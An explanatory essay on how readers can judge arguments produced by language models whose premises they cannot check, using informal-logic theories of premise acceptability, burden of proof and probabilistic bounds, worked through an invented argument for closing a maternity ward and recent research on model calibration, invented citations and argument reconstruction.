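# Evaluating the reasonableness of arguments produced by language models

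## Judging an argument whose premises cannot be checked

People often ask language models to argue for something, such as a tax, a diagnosis or the closure of a hospital ward. The model usually produces a well-written argument within seconds, whether or not the argument gives readers a reason to believe its conclusion. Readers will find it hard to tell whether it does when the argument rests on claims they cannot check.

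Most of the vocabulary below comes from informal logic, a field in which philosophers study how to judge everyday arguments. It took shape in North American universities in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, it grew partly out of teachers' dissatisfaction with formal logic as a tool for judging arguments in newspapers, parliament and court.

### Validity and soundness

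An argument consists of premises offered as reasons for accepting a conclusion. "The weather report indicates heavy rain this afternoon, so you should take an umbrella" has one premise, before the "so", and one conclusion, after it. It also relies on an unstated premise, perhaps that getting wet is worse than carrying an umbrella all day. Most real arguments have unstated premises like this.

A deductive argument offers its premises as a guarantee of its conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines such an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. It gives the example that all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid because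 the conclusion follows from the premises, but it is unsound because the premises are false. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so finding a fault in an argument removes one reason to believe its conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false.

Soundness is the natural first standard because it guarantees a true conclusion, but a reader cannot confirm that an argument is sound without knowing that every premise is true. *Evaluating Arguments* caps the verdict on soundness at the poorest verdict given to any premise or to the logic. If the logic is good and the premises are only probably true, the argument is at best probably sound. If the reader can't tell whether one premise is true, the verdict on the whole argument can be no better than "can't tell", however strong the other premises are. The reader can still judge the argument unsound if another premise is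 known to be false or an inference fails.

A reader who is fairly confident in each premise should be less confident that all of them are true. If four unrelated premises each have an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The conclusion may be more likely than that, since it could be true for reasons outside the argument, but the argument itself does not show that it is.

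### The maternity ward argument

The following example is invented. No such ward exists, no model wrote the argument, and none of the premises reports a real finding. Suppose that a resident of a small town asks a language model whether the maternity ward at the local hospital should close, and the model argues that it should:

- **P1.** Local births will fall by a third over the next ten years.
- **P2.** Maternity units with few births have worse outcomes.
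- **P3.** Most of the ward's staff plan to leave.
- **P4.** Mothers' safety outweighs a short journey.
- **Conclusion.** The ward should close.

The argument is not valid. All four premises could be true and it might still be right to keep the ward open, for instance if the nearest large hospital had no room for more patients. A reader can make the argument valid by adding a fifth premise, that the ward should close if the other four are true. Some informal logicians treat all everyday arguments this way, but anyone who doubted the inference will now doubt the added premise instead. Apart from that problem, the reader cannot check any of the original four premises, and the reason is different for each.

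P1 is a forecast about births that have not happened yet, so nobody can verify it today. Anyone with access to the register will be able to check it in ten years, but that is too late for a hospital board that has to decide this spring.

P4 is a value judgement that weighs one good against another, so waiting will not settle it. Two people who agree on every fact about the ward could still disagree about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informal logic notes that many real arguments depend on moral claims, although it is unclear whether such claims can be true or false. In practice, people ask whether such a premise is reasonable to hold. P4 also contains a factual claim, that the journey is short, which can be checked on a map.

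Specialists can check P2, but most residents can't. Small units may treat a different mix of patients from large ones, so it takes data and statistical training to separate the effect of a unit's size from the effect of who gives birth there. These residents have to rely on experts, and to ask whether the person cited is an expert in the right field and whether other experts agree.

The difficulty with P3 is its source. It is a claim about particular people in a particular building, but the model cites no survey or letter, and the resident has no reason to think that it had access to one. A language model can produce a sentence like P3 simply because such sentences appear in arguments for closing wards. Among people, a bare assertion usually counts for something. *The Social Epistemology of Argument* quotes the philosopher H. H. Price, who reckoned that in nine cases out of ten we give at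 least some credence to what we hear or read. That habit is sensible when the speaker has probably been to the ward or talked to someone who works there. A model's assertion also counts for something when thousands of documents cover the subject, as they do the boiling point of water but not the plans of a few midwives in one town.

Logicians have traditionally separated the arguer from the argument, and have tended to treat it as a fallacy to reject a claim because of a defect in the person making it. This rule works well for the step from premises to conclusion, because whether P1 to P4 support closure does not depend on who wrote them. But it cannot hold for a premise like P3, where the only evidence is that the arguer asserted it.

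A premise that has not been verified may still be verifiable. P3 is the clearest case, since a call to the ward manager might settle it in five minutes, though rereading the model's answer would not. P2 probably has a published literature, and the resident could at least learn from a review article whether specialists agree. Even P1 can be partly checked, because the number of births in each of the last ten years is on record, and a forecast of a one-third fall is more plausible after a decade of decline than after a decade of growth.

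Even when a premise about the future cannot be checked, readers can look up what experts expect. The same encyclopedia entry discusses an argument from a radio commentary that the world's population will grow from six to nine billion in the next fifteen years, so if everyone is to eat, we must find food for three billion more people. The entry treats the argument as valid and its premise as reasonable though uncertain, and infers that the conclusion is reasonable and uncertain to the same degree. The general point is right, but the premise is a poor example of a reasonable one. World population passed six billion in 1999 and did not reach eight billion until 2022. Listeners could not have known that at the time, but they could have found that United Nations projections from around the turn of the century put nine billion near 2050, which was enough reason to doubt the broadcast.

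### The model as an arguer

*The Concept of an Argument* points out that one can consider an argument for a policy even if nobody has ever used it. This was once mainly an exercise for philosophers, but language models have made it common. If the resident asks the same model for the case against closure, it will write that just as fluently and supply premises to support it, such as a claim that a new housing estate will bring young families to the town. Either answer takes very little effort to produce. The company behind the model has a reputation to protect, but the model has none of its own at stake in the exchange, and people at the next council meeting won't remember that it was wrong about the last ward.

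People rely more than they notice on the fact that a particular person is making an argument. When a midwife argues for closing the ward she works on, her willingness to do so is evidence that closure is wise, because she could lose her job if she succeeds and her colleagues will hold it against her if she is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) reports that arguers who seem more knowledgeable and trustworthy get a better hearing for their arguments. A language model's willingness to argue for closure provides almost no evidence, because a user who asks for the case for closure will get one whether or not closure is wise. Receiving the argument should therefore not change the user's opinion. Its content can, but only as far as the user has grounds for believing the premises.

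People often discount an argument because the arguer stands to gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Danish television debate about separating church and state, in which a speaker told viewers to ignore his opponent because the man wanted the separation for his own benefit. That is an attack on the person, but it also raises a fair question about a conflict of interest. A model that argues for closing a maternity ward gains nothing from the closure. Its training and the wording of the user's request can still bias what it writes, so the lack of a personal stake doesn't show that its argument is neutral.

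### What reasonableness means

Since antiquity, writers have judged arguments in three ways. On the logical view, a good argument justifies its conclusion. On the dialectical view, a good argument is a proper move in an exchange between people who disagree, which is why *Bingo! Promising Developments In Argumentation Theory* (2014) associates this view with reasonable procedure. On the rhetorical view, a good argument persuades its audience. P3 could easily win a council vote without justifying its conclusion.

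As a standard for arguments like the one about the ward, reasonableness is closest to the logical view, but it also depends on what the reader can know. An argument is reasonable to the extent that it deserves to count as a good reason, given that knowledge. It doesn't have to prove its conclusion, though convincing many people isn't enough to make it reasonable.

The idea comes from epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, which Goldman (2003) suggested is perhaps the best point of view from which to judge how good an argument is. Richard Feldman had already worked out a version, which Russell (1997) restated and amended in *Good Arguments and Fallacies*. Feldman held that good arguments give people reason to believe their conclusions, and that soundness is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. It isn't necessary because an argument from past experience can be good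 without guaranteeing its conclusion, and a deductive argument can be good when it starts from a well-supported premise that happens to be false. It isn't sufficient either. If the staff really do plan to leave, every other premise is true and the fifth premise makes the inference valid, then the argument is sound. But a resident who has only the model's word for P3 still has no good reason to believe P3, so the argument gives her no good reason to believe that the ward should close.

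Russell's own account sets four conditions for an argument to be good for a particular person:

1. She has good reason to believe all the premises taken together.
2. The premises really do support the conclusion, either by guaranteeing it or by making it probable.
3. Nothing else she has reason to believe defeats that support.
4. She has good reason to think that the premises support the conclusion.

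Russell requires the second condition, where Feldman had accepted the fourth instead. This keeps an argument from counting as good merely because a careful reader finds it convincing. An argument that uses one word in two senses may convince a careful reader, but Russell would still call it a bad argument for that reader and for everyone else. An example borrowed from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga illustrates the third condition. A student has good reason to believe that nine out of ten Frisians cannot swim and that Feike is a Frisian, and concludes that Feike cannot swim. But the student also knows that Feike is a lifeguard and that nine out of ten Frisian lifeguards can swim.

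The same argument can therefore be reasonable for one reader and unreasonable for another. A ward manager with a stack of resignation letters has excellent grounds for P3, while a resident with only a chat window has none. Some philosophers object to leaving truth out of the assessment. The University of Hong Kong's *Good Arguments* requires premises to be true as well as plausible. Allen argues in *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy* that a theory can include two standards: a good argument must have true premises, and an argument that is good relative to its audience must have premises which that audience is justified in accepting as true. Even if a good argument must have true premises, the resident cannot apply that requirement to a premise whose truth she cannot discover, so she needs to know when she may accept a premise without verifying it.

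A reasonable argument can have a false conclusion. Suppose that a witness at a trial says he saw the accused pull the trigger, a ballistics report traces the bullet to the accused's gun, and the accused had emailed the victim a threat. The jury has strong reason to convict, but the accused may still be innocent if the witness misidentified him and someone else had taken the gun. In that case, the prosecutor's argument was reasonable even though its conclusion was false. *Feldman on the Epistemic Value of Truth* discusses passages in which Feldman maintained that a person who follows the evidence to a false belief has still succeeded in believing as she ought, while one who reasons badly and happens to reach the truth has not. Likewise, the ward forecast may still have been reasonable to act on even if births rise after all. If the staff all leave next month, P3 will have been true, but a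 resident who believed it only because the model stated it will have been right by luck.

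## When an unverified premise is acceptable

People routinely accept unverified premises, often sensibly. A patient takes a pharmacist's word about a dose, and a juror takes a witness's word about the colour of a car. Since the 1970s, many informal logicians have held that a good argument needs acceptable premises rather than true ones, though they disagree about what makes a premise acceptable.

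### From truth to acceptability

In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin considered whether premises must be true, known to be true, or accepted. A true premise gives no reason to people who have no idea that it is true. Requiring knowledge is too strict, because people usually have to argue from something less. Hamblin therefore favoured acceptance. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) explains that Hamblin had in mind an arguer who wants to convince someone and will fail, even with a valid argument, unless that person grants the premises. He also called truth and validity "onlookers' concepts", because they require a view of the dispute from outside. If two residents disagree about P1 and one insists that it is true, she has told the other only that she accepts it.

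According to McMaster University course notes on the book, Hamblin replaced a normative idea with a descriptive one. Whether someone accepts P3 is a fact about that person, and a resident who has heard rumours about the ward may accept it at once. One comment in the notes is that acceptance seems too weak a standard compared with rational acceptability.

Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair brought acceptability into teaching as a standard for premises with their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many later systems follow them in requiring acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. Johnson and Blair still expected true premises from anyone trying to establish facts about the world, but they regarded "that premise is false" as a criticism of an argument's substance rather than its logic.

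Trudy Govier, whose textbook *A Practical Study of Argument* adopts a similar set of three conditions, calls a premise acceptable when it is reasonable for the person addressed to accept it. She argues that a good argument doesn't need true premises. Past scientists reasoned responsibly from beliefs we now think false, and she considers it unreasonable to say that none of their arguments was ever cogent. Allen replies that someone who requires true premises can agree that those scientists were justified in thinking their arguments cogent, and add that they were mistaken. He also notes that a truth requirement could come with practical guidance on telling which propositions are true. This makes little difference for the resident, because such guidance would have her check much the same evidence as Govier's conditions.

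Johnson later changed his mind and argued, in *The Problem Of Truth For Theories Of Argument* (1998), that truth should be one of the requirements and that theories which drop it still use it. In his own textbook, he and Blair called two premises inconsistent if they could not both be true, and tested relevance by supposing a premise true and asking what followed for the conclusion. This is a good argument that a theory of argument needs the concept of truth, but it doesn't show that a reader must establish that each premise is true. She can work out what would follow from P1 without knowing whether births will fall.

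Johnson also set out the case against his own position, including an example of a premise that is only just false. An arguer says that all major cities threw parties for the start of 1998. Tokyo and Madrid did not, but the argument may be just as strong. Likewise, if local births fell by 30 per cent, P1 would be false, but the case for closure would hardly change.

### Govier's conditions

Allen quotes Govier's conditions from the 2010 edition of her textbook. A premise is acceptable if it meets any one of the following (the examples are invented):

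1. A cogent subargument supports it. "The town will have fewer young families" might rest on figures for school enrolment and house sales.
2. The arguer or someone else has supported it elsewhere, and the arguer says so. A councillor takes a cost figure from a published audit and names the audit.
3. Reasoning alone shows that it is true. If births fall by a third, two-thirds of them remain.
4. It is common knowledge. Babies arrive at night as well as by day.
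5. Appropriate testimony supports it. A midwife says that she worked nine night shifts last month.
6. An appropriate appeal to authority supports it. An obstetrician describes the standard treatment for heavy bleeding after birth.
7. The reader doesn't know it to be acceptable but grants it provisionally. A board member says, "Suppose the forecast is right."

Testimony is acceptable only if it is plausible, comes from a reliable source and keeps to what the speaker has experienced. In an appeal to authority, the expert must have made the claim and be credible in the context. The claim must fall within the expert's field, the field must be a genuine area of knowledge, and the experts in it must agree. Spangler's *Review of Govier* also lists a condition from the second edition, that the expert should have no vested interest in the claim and no history of dishonesty on related matters.

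Govier also lists five faults, any one of which makes a premise unacceptable:

1. Common knowledge, reasoning or a reliable source refutes it. "Nobody in the town has given birth this year" fails if the register lists forty births.
2. Reasoning alone shows that it is false. "Two-thirds of last year's labours took longer than the median labour" is an example.
3. It contradicts another premise. The ward cannot have empty beds every night and also turn women away every night for lack of beds.
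4. It is so vague or ambiguous that nobody could say what evidence would bear on it. "The ward is unsustainable" might concern money, staffing or safety.
5. Nobody would accept it without already accepting the conclusion. "Keeping the ward open is indefensible" begs the question.

If a stranger says that the hospital's boiler is fourteen years old, the listener may have nothing that supports or refutes the claim. She then needs to know whether the stranger has to back the claim or she has to challenge it.

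### Presumption and burden of proof

James Freeman's *Acceptable Premises* (2005) deals with premises that no further argument supports. He holds that such a premise is acceptable when there is a presumption in its favour. He builds on the philosopher Robert Pinto's definition, under which there is a presumption for a claim at some point in a discussion if the other person must either concede it or make a case against it. The burden of proof, the duty to supply reasons, then falls on the doubter. Without a presumption, the arguer has to support the claim before anyone needs to answer it.

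For Freeman, whether there is a presumption in favor of a belief depends on how the belief arises. Perception and memory can create a presumption for beliefs about what happened, and moral intuition can do so for beliefs about what is good. Mark Weinstein's review of *Acceptable Premises* quotes the book's motto, "Consider the source". The source must work properly, operate in the right surroundings, be aimed at producing true beliefs and be objectively reliable. Eyesight, for example, meets these conditions in daylight but not in thick fog.

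Freeman adds that the evidence for a claim is not enough if the harm from accepting the claim by mistake would outweigh the burden of getting more evidence. A resident chatting about the ward over dinner can therefore accept P3 on weaker evidence than a board about to vote on closing the ward. The reader needs good evidence for the claim, no awareness of evidence against it, and awareness that the harm from a mistake would not outweigh the burden of getting more evidence. She doesn't have to prove that the source is reliable, because Freeman thinks that such a rule would leave hardly anyone with justified beliefs.

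Weinstein doubts that this account covers enough premises. He writes that anyone can see a tree, but it is less clear that anyone can see a tree that is a sign of environmental damage. Disputes tend to depend on premises of the second kind. P2 is one of them, since its source is a whole research literature.

The burden of proof matters more when the arguer is a language model, because a model can produce premises much faster than anyone can check them. If every assertion were presumed true until refuted, someone who received twenty premises in ten seconds would have to concede them or spend far longer refuting them. It is fairer to ask whoever presents the model's argument to support its premises. Critical questions, which are standard challenges to a familiar pattern of argument, can also shift the burden.

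### Whether acceptability is only agreement

One objection is that "acceptable" will come to mean "accepted". Spangler worried that students would read "acceptable" as "I accept it", and Johnson feared that the standard would promote relativism. If they were right, a model could make P3 acceptable, and so make a bad argument good, just by persuading the resident that P3 is true.

This objection applies to Hamblin's standard but much less to Govier's. On her account, a premise is acceptable to someone who can believe it "without violating any standard of evidence or plausibility". Allen takes this to require that the audience be justified in accepting the premise as true. A resident who believes P3 because the model sounded sure of it doesn't meet that requirement, however firmly she believes it. Lumer (2026) likewise defends a theory on which the aim of an argument is justified belief, so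 agreement alone is not enough.

The condition about common knowledge is harder to defend. Govier's second edition extended it to claims that are very widely believed and have no widely known evidence against them. A whole town can share a mistaken belief of that kind, so popularity can be mistaken for acceptability under this condition. Spangler suggests asking whether the belief has survived criticism or has never faced any. *Accepting Premises And Systems Of Belief* (2006) observes that few people have tried thoroughly to show that some common knowledge holds everywhere. Language models could make the problem worse, since thousands of people who ask the same model the same question may end up sharing a belief that none of them has checked.

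### A model's word as testimony

*A Critical-Rationalist Approach To Premise Acceptability* (2010) treats accepting a premise as a case of accepting testimony. It holds that people believe what they hear or read unless they have a reason not to, and that they need no positive reason to believe it. Even by this lenient standard, the resident has a reason to doubt P3, because the model has no evident access to the staff. Govier's condition is stricter, since it covers only what the speaker has experienced. A model has never worked on the ward, so at best it is repeating someone else's report, and the reader needs to know whose.

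Listeners consider whether a human witness is competent and sincere, whether she has been right before, and whether other sources agree with her. All of these are harder to judge for a model, some more than others.

Researchers can learn a lot about a model's competence by testing it on medical or legal questions with known answers. Good results in medicine would give some reason to believe what the model writes about P2, but not P3, which depends on information about one ward's staff. If the model found a staff survey through a search tool and linked to it, the resident could read the survey herself instead of relying on the model's word.

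Sincerity matters in a human witness because a competent person may still lie. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, and the resident can't settle whether this one is sincere by asking it. Researchers can, however, measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. About 80 per cent of the answers a well-calibrated model gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Such a model's expressions of doubt would be useful even if it were insincere in some deeper sense.

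Someone can establish a model's track record by checking a large sample of its claims. The claims must be of the relevant kind and come from the version in use, which companies replace often. The resident's own experience is a poor substitute because she has probably checked only a few answers, and people sometimes keep trusting an assistant that is consistently wrong.

Comparing a premise with other sources is usually the most practical test, since it requires no knowledge of how the model works. The sources have to be independent, so asking the same model again doesn't count, and a second model may have learned from the same documents. A newspaper article isn't independent evidence either if the journalist got the claim from a chatbot.

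The resident also should not rely on a model to notice when an answer contradicts itself. Galitsky tested this in *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification*, using three sets of 1,000 questions and answers with incompatible details planted in half of each set. OpenAI's GPT-5 had F1 scores between 0.49 and 0.61 at detecting them. An F1 score combines the share of flagged answers that are faulty with the share of faulty answers that are flagged. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.67. Galitsky then added a program that translated the reasoning into formal rules and looked for counter-arguments, which raised the scores to between 0.67 and 0.80. The planted details were random, so the experiment is weak evidence about subtler contradictions, and newer models may do better.

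### Invented sources and stated confidence

A reader who accepts a model's citation without checking it is still trusting the model, because models sometimes invent citations. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a claim against Qatar National Bank in which the claimant's side had cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. The claimant had used AI tools for the research, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about a hundred invented citations in roughly fifty of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and they affect about 1% of the papers, but those papers had all passed expert review.

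Both cases show that a citation is worth little until someone has opened the source. Even a real source may not support the claim, so the resident should also read the relevant passage. Because both cases concern documents that people chose to submit, they don't show how often a model invents a source when someone asks it a question.

Evidence on stated confidence is mixed. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their confidence in each answer to a set of very hard academic questions. All the models in the original results had calibration errors above 70 per cent, which means they usually gave wrong answers with high confidence. However, the researchers kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, so the results exaggerate those models' overconfidence on ordinary questions, and newer models have since replaced them.

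Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the way tests are scored encourages confident errors. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right therefore averages *p* points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so it scores better by always guessing. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. Guessing then raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 per cent, for example, each error loses three points.

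Figures that OpenAI published alongside the paper illustrate the difference. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions, got 24 per cent right and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent, got 22 per cent right and got 26 per cent wrong. The two models got about the same share of all questions right, but when the newer one gave an answer, it was much more likely to be correct. Readers therefore can't assume that unhedged answers from different models are equally reliable. Results on general factual questions also don't show how well a model's confidence would match its accuracy on questions about the plans of hospital staff.

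### Granting a premise for the sake of argument

Govier's last condition lets a reader who can't establish a premise grant it provisionally, as long as she also treats the conclusion as provisional. If the resident grants P3 this way, she may conclude only that the ward should close if most of its staff plan to leave. Spangler points out that "accept" can mean either believing a premise or just supposing it. People suppose a claim without believing it when they want to show that it leads to an absurd result.

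Conditional acceptance also helps the resident decide what to check. Suppose she grants the other premises and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that closure is right if most of the staff plan to leave (P3), and a 30 per cent chance if they don't. If she doesn't know whether P3 is true and gives it even odds, her confidence in closure should be 60 per cent (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3). Finding out would raise that to 90 or lower it to 30, so it is well worth a phone call. If her two figures were 90 and 85, P3 would hardly affect her confidence, and she could check another premise instead.

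The main danger is that the condition gets lost as people repeat the argument. For example, a model writes that the ward should close if the staff leave as expected, a councillor tells colleagues that the analysis supports closure, and by the vote, nobody remembers that the staff's departure was an assumption.

The reviewer of *Acceptable Premises* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* wonders whether Freeman's theory makes every conclusion only a presumption, since every argument starts from presumptions. Perhaps it does, but a presumption still differs from a supposition, because people can suppose anything they like, while a presumption needs a reliable source that nobody has yet defeated.

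### The four premises about the ward

P4, that mothers' safety outweighs a short journey, is the most acceptable of the premises. Freeman allows moral intuition to create a presumption in a premise's favor, and few people would deny that safety matters more than a little inconvenience. But the presumption holds only if the journey is short. A fifty-minute journey on a winter night may itself put mothers at risk, in which case the premise no longer compares safety with convenience.

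P2 can become acceptable by appeal to authority if the resident finds that specialists agree on it. She would also have to ask how few births and which outcomes P2 refers to, because the model's wording comes close to the fault Govier calls vagueness.

The forecast in P1 cannot be testimony, since nobody has experienced the next ten years. A subargument based on the record of past births could support P1, but the model didn't give one, so for now the resident can accept P1 only provisionally.

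P3, the claim that most of the staff plan to leave, has the least support. The model gave no subargument for it and named no one who had supported it elsewhere. The claim isn't common knowledge, and reasoning alone can't establish it. The model can't testify to it, having no experience of the ward, and no field of expertise covers the staff's private plans. But none of Govier's five faults applies, so the resident has no grounds for calling P3 false. She can suppose it is true and see what follows, but the board should not act on it, because a mistaken closure would be far worse than the trouble of asking the staff.

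## Whether the premises would support the conclusion

The resident can't establish that births will fall or that the staff plan to leave, but she can suppose both are true and ask whether the ward should then close. To answer, she needs some idea of how hospitals work, but not the birth register or a staff survey.

In *Are There Methods of Informal Logic?*, Hansen calls judging whether premises would support a conclusion "illative evaluation", and thinks informal logic should be limited to it. He argues that economists know better than logicians whether a premise about the economy is acceptable, and that logicians can add little beyond pointing out vagueness, ambiguity and inconsistency. If logicians assessed only arguments whose premises need no special knowledge, he adds, they would have few important arguments left to judge. Most informal logicians still assess premises as well, but the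 resident can start Hansen's narrower task tonight with only the model's answer in front of her.

### Relevance and sufficiency

A premise is relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion. Premises are sufficient if, assuming they are true, they support the conclusion enough for someone to accept it. The resident can test for both by supposing that a premise is true and asking what difference it makes to the conclusion. "The ward was repainted last year" is irrelevant because it makes no difference to whether the ward should close. "One of the midwives is about to retire" is relevant because it counts slightly in favour of closure, but it is far from sufficient.

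If an argument's premises are all irrelevant, they are also insufficient, because premises that give no support cannot give enough. Relevant premises can be insufficient too, as the example of the retiring midwife shows. An argument with one irrelevant premise can still get enough support from its others. If a model pads its answer with the history of the hospital, the resident can ignore that part and judge the rest.

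The amount of support an argument needs depends on what its conclusion claims. P1 to P4 probably support "the board should review the ward's future" well enough, even if they don't sufficiently support "the ward should close". Weakening the conclusion is often the easiest way to repair an argument, and a reader can do it without learning anything new about the premises.

### Support that new information can defeat

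When premises guarantee a conclusion, no new information can weaken the inference. Most everyday arguments offer only defeasible support, meaning that new information can defeat it even though every premise remains true.

Suppose most of the ward's staff do plan to leave, but the resident then learns that a larger hospital has offered to lend midwives for as long as needed. P3 is still true, but it now gives much less reason to close the ward. A judgement that defeasible premises are sufficient is therefore provisional. It also depends on what the arguer left out, and a model asked to make the case for closure may well not mention the offer.

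Informal logicians call a defeasible argument conductive when its reasons are meant to be sufficient together, though none is decisive alone. The case for closing the ward is most naturally read as a conductive argument. This makes it hard to judge whether its four premises are sufficient, because the model's output includes no explanation of how they combine.

### Reconstructing an argument

To see how premises combine, informal logicians first rewrite the argument in a standard form. The procedure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comes down to four steps:

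1. List the conclusion and the stated premises as plain sentences, leaving out repetition and digressions and turning rhetorical questions into claims.
2. Clarify whatever is vague or incomplete.
3. Add the unstated premises on which the argument depends.
4. Mark which premises support which conclusion, and whether they do so together or separately.

The third step often uncovers the real disagreement. The encyclopedia's example is a Humane Society co-ordinator who supported a prison sentence for an organiser of dog fights because the usual minor penalties would not deter people enough. The co-ordinator assumed that penalties should deter and that prison would deter better. Someone who thinks punishment should be about restitution can agree that minor penalties deter too little and still reject the argument.

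In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reconstruct 3,175 arguments, including their unstated premises, from sources such as debating handbooks, newspaper columns and other language models. On average, about 41 per cent of an argument's premises were unstated. The share was 52 per cent in a debating handbook from 2010 and 38 per cent in ordinary arguments written by OpenAI's GPT-5 models. These figures are approximate, because a different reconstruction of the same argument might add more or fewer premises.

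A reader can usually supply an unstated premise in several ways. The principle of charity favours the reading that makes the argument most credible, which often means adding the weakest premise that connects the stated premises to the conclusion. "Small maternity wards should always close" would connect them, but it is stronger than the argument needs, and a single well-run rural ward would refute it.

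In the ward argument, the resident should begin by clarifying P2. A ward with 6,000 births a year would still have 4,000 after a fall of a third, and hardly anyone would call that few. P2 has to mean that units as small as this one will become have worse outcomes than the units that would replace them. The fifth premise mentioned earlier, that the ward should close if the other four are true, gives her nothing to investigate. It helps to ask why it would be true:

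- **P5.** If P1 to P4 are true, the ward should close, because no better remedy exists.

Adding P5 makes the argument valid, and also shows that the model didn't compare closure with any alternatives. The hospital might borrow midwives from a larger unit, pay its own staff to stay, or keep the ward for low-risk births and send other mothers elsewhere. The resident can notice this omission without knowing whether any of the original premises are true, and it is a more serious fault than the missing source for P3.

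The last step is to mark the inferences. P1 and P2 are linked premises because a fall in births matters here only if small units are worse, and that matters only if this unit will be small. P3 could be a separate reason, since a ward without midwives can't run at any size. But as P5 stands, the argument needs all of its premises. Whether premises work together or separately matters a lot when the reader is unsure of them.

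### How uncertainty adds up

The uncertainty of a claim is one minus its probability, so a claim with a probability of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1. A result associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams is that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises:

*u*(C) ≤ *u*(A₁) + *u*(A₂) + … + *u*(Aₙ)

If an argument is valid, the probability that its conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that its premises are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Suppes with first establishing this in 1966. *The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) explains it with a matchbox one unit long, which represents every possibility. Two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 units long, represent two premises. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so to fit lengthwise in the box they must overlap by at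 least 0.7. The overlap represents the possibilities in which both premises are true. In a valid argument the conclusion is true in all of those, so its probability is at least 0.7.

Suppose those two matches represent P1 and P2, and the resident gives P3 a probability of 0.7 and grants P4 and P5. (The numbers are invented.) If a third match, 0.7 long, represents P3, all three matches must overlap for a length of at least 0.4, so the conclusion that the ward should close has a probability of at least 0.4. The formula gives the same answer, because the uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 add up to 0.6, and subtracting that from 1 leaves 0.4.

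This is the worst case, in which no two premises are ever false together. If P1 to P3 are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.504 (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). It could be as high as 0.7 if they tend to be true together, as they might if the midwives are leaving because births are falling. As before, these figures leave out other reasons for closure.

The guarantee holds only for valid arguments. Edgington gives the example of someone who thinks Mary is 90 per cent likely to outscore John in a test and John is 80 per cent likely to outscore Sue. That person must think Mary is at least 70 per cent likely to outscore Sue. If the three are playing tennis instead, the same percentages guarantee nothing about Mary's match with Sue, because Sue can beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue. Without P5, the ward argument is also invalid, so the probabilities of its premises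 guarantee nothing about its conclusion. If the resident gives P5 a probability of 0.6 instead of granting it, the premises' uncertainties add up to 1 and the conclusion's guaranteed minimum probability falls to zero.

A long argument can therefore give little reason to accept its conclusion even though every step is plausible. With ten premises at 0.95 each, the probability that all are true is at least 0.5, and about 0.6 if they are independent. With twenty, the minimum is zero, and the probability under independence is about 0.36. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket will almost certainly lose, yet one will win. Adams and Levine point out that this paradox depends on the large number of premises. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, discuss a related effect in which inferences with more premises leave a wider range of possible probabilities for the conclusion.

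Small doubts about each premise can add up to a large doubt in an argument of ordinary length. The arguments that Ryu and colleagues reconstructed had about eight premises on average, counting the implicit ones. If each of eight premises has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them are true could be as low as 0.2, and is about 0.43 if they are independent. Leaving some premises unstated would make the argument look shorter without making it more certain.

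Extra premises don't weaken an argument when they are separate reasons for its conclusion. Suppose the staff's departure would be enough to justify closure on its own, and so would the premises about births taken together. With everything else granted, the minimum probability rises from 0.4 to 0.7, even though the resident is no more confident in any premise. If the premises are independent, the probability that at least one of the two reasons holds is about 0.92. It is therefore useful to check whether the conclusion of a long answer depends on every point or whether several points could each support it alone.

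### How well models judge support

Ryu and colleagues tested whether models could reconstruct an argument as a set of premises that entail its conclusion. A model translated each reconstruction into formal logic, and a program checked whether the conclusion followed. When the researchers simply prompted models to reconstruct arguments, between 39 and 81 per cent of the reconstructions were valid. GPT-5.2 did best, at its highest reasoning setting, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 60 per cent. These scores are low for a task in which the model may add any missing premise.

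The researchers then built a system that retries failed reconstructions. It also checks whether the premises represent the original accurately, include everything needed and leave out the rest. All its reconstructions were valid, largely because it rejects invalid ones. It barely beat GPT-5.2 on faithfulness to the original argument, with GPT-5.2's versions winning 48.8 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also ran the system, judged these comparisons and chose correctly in 89.5 per cent of the cases that people checked.

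Valid reconstructions do not show that the original arguments were good. The system makes defeasible arguments valid by adding a premise that the conclusion is true if the other premises are. It could do the same for the ward argument without checking whether the hospital might borrow midwives.

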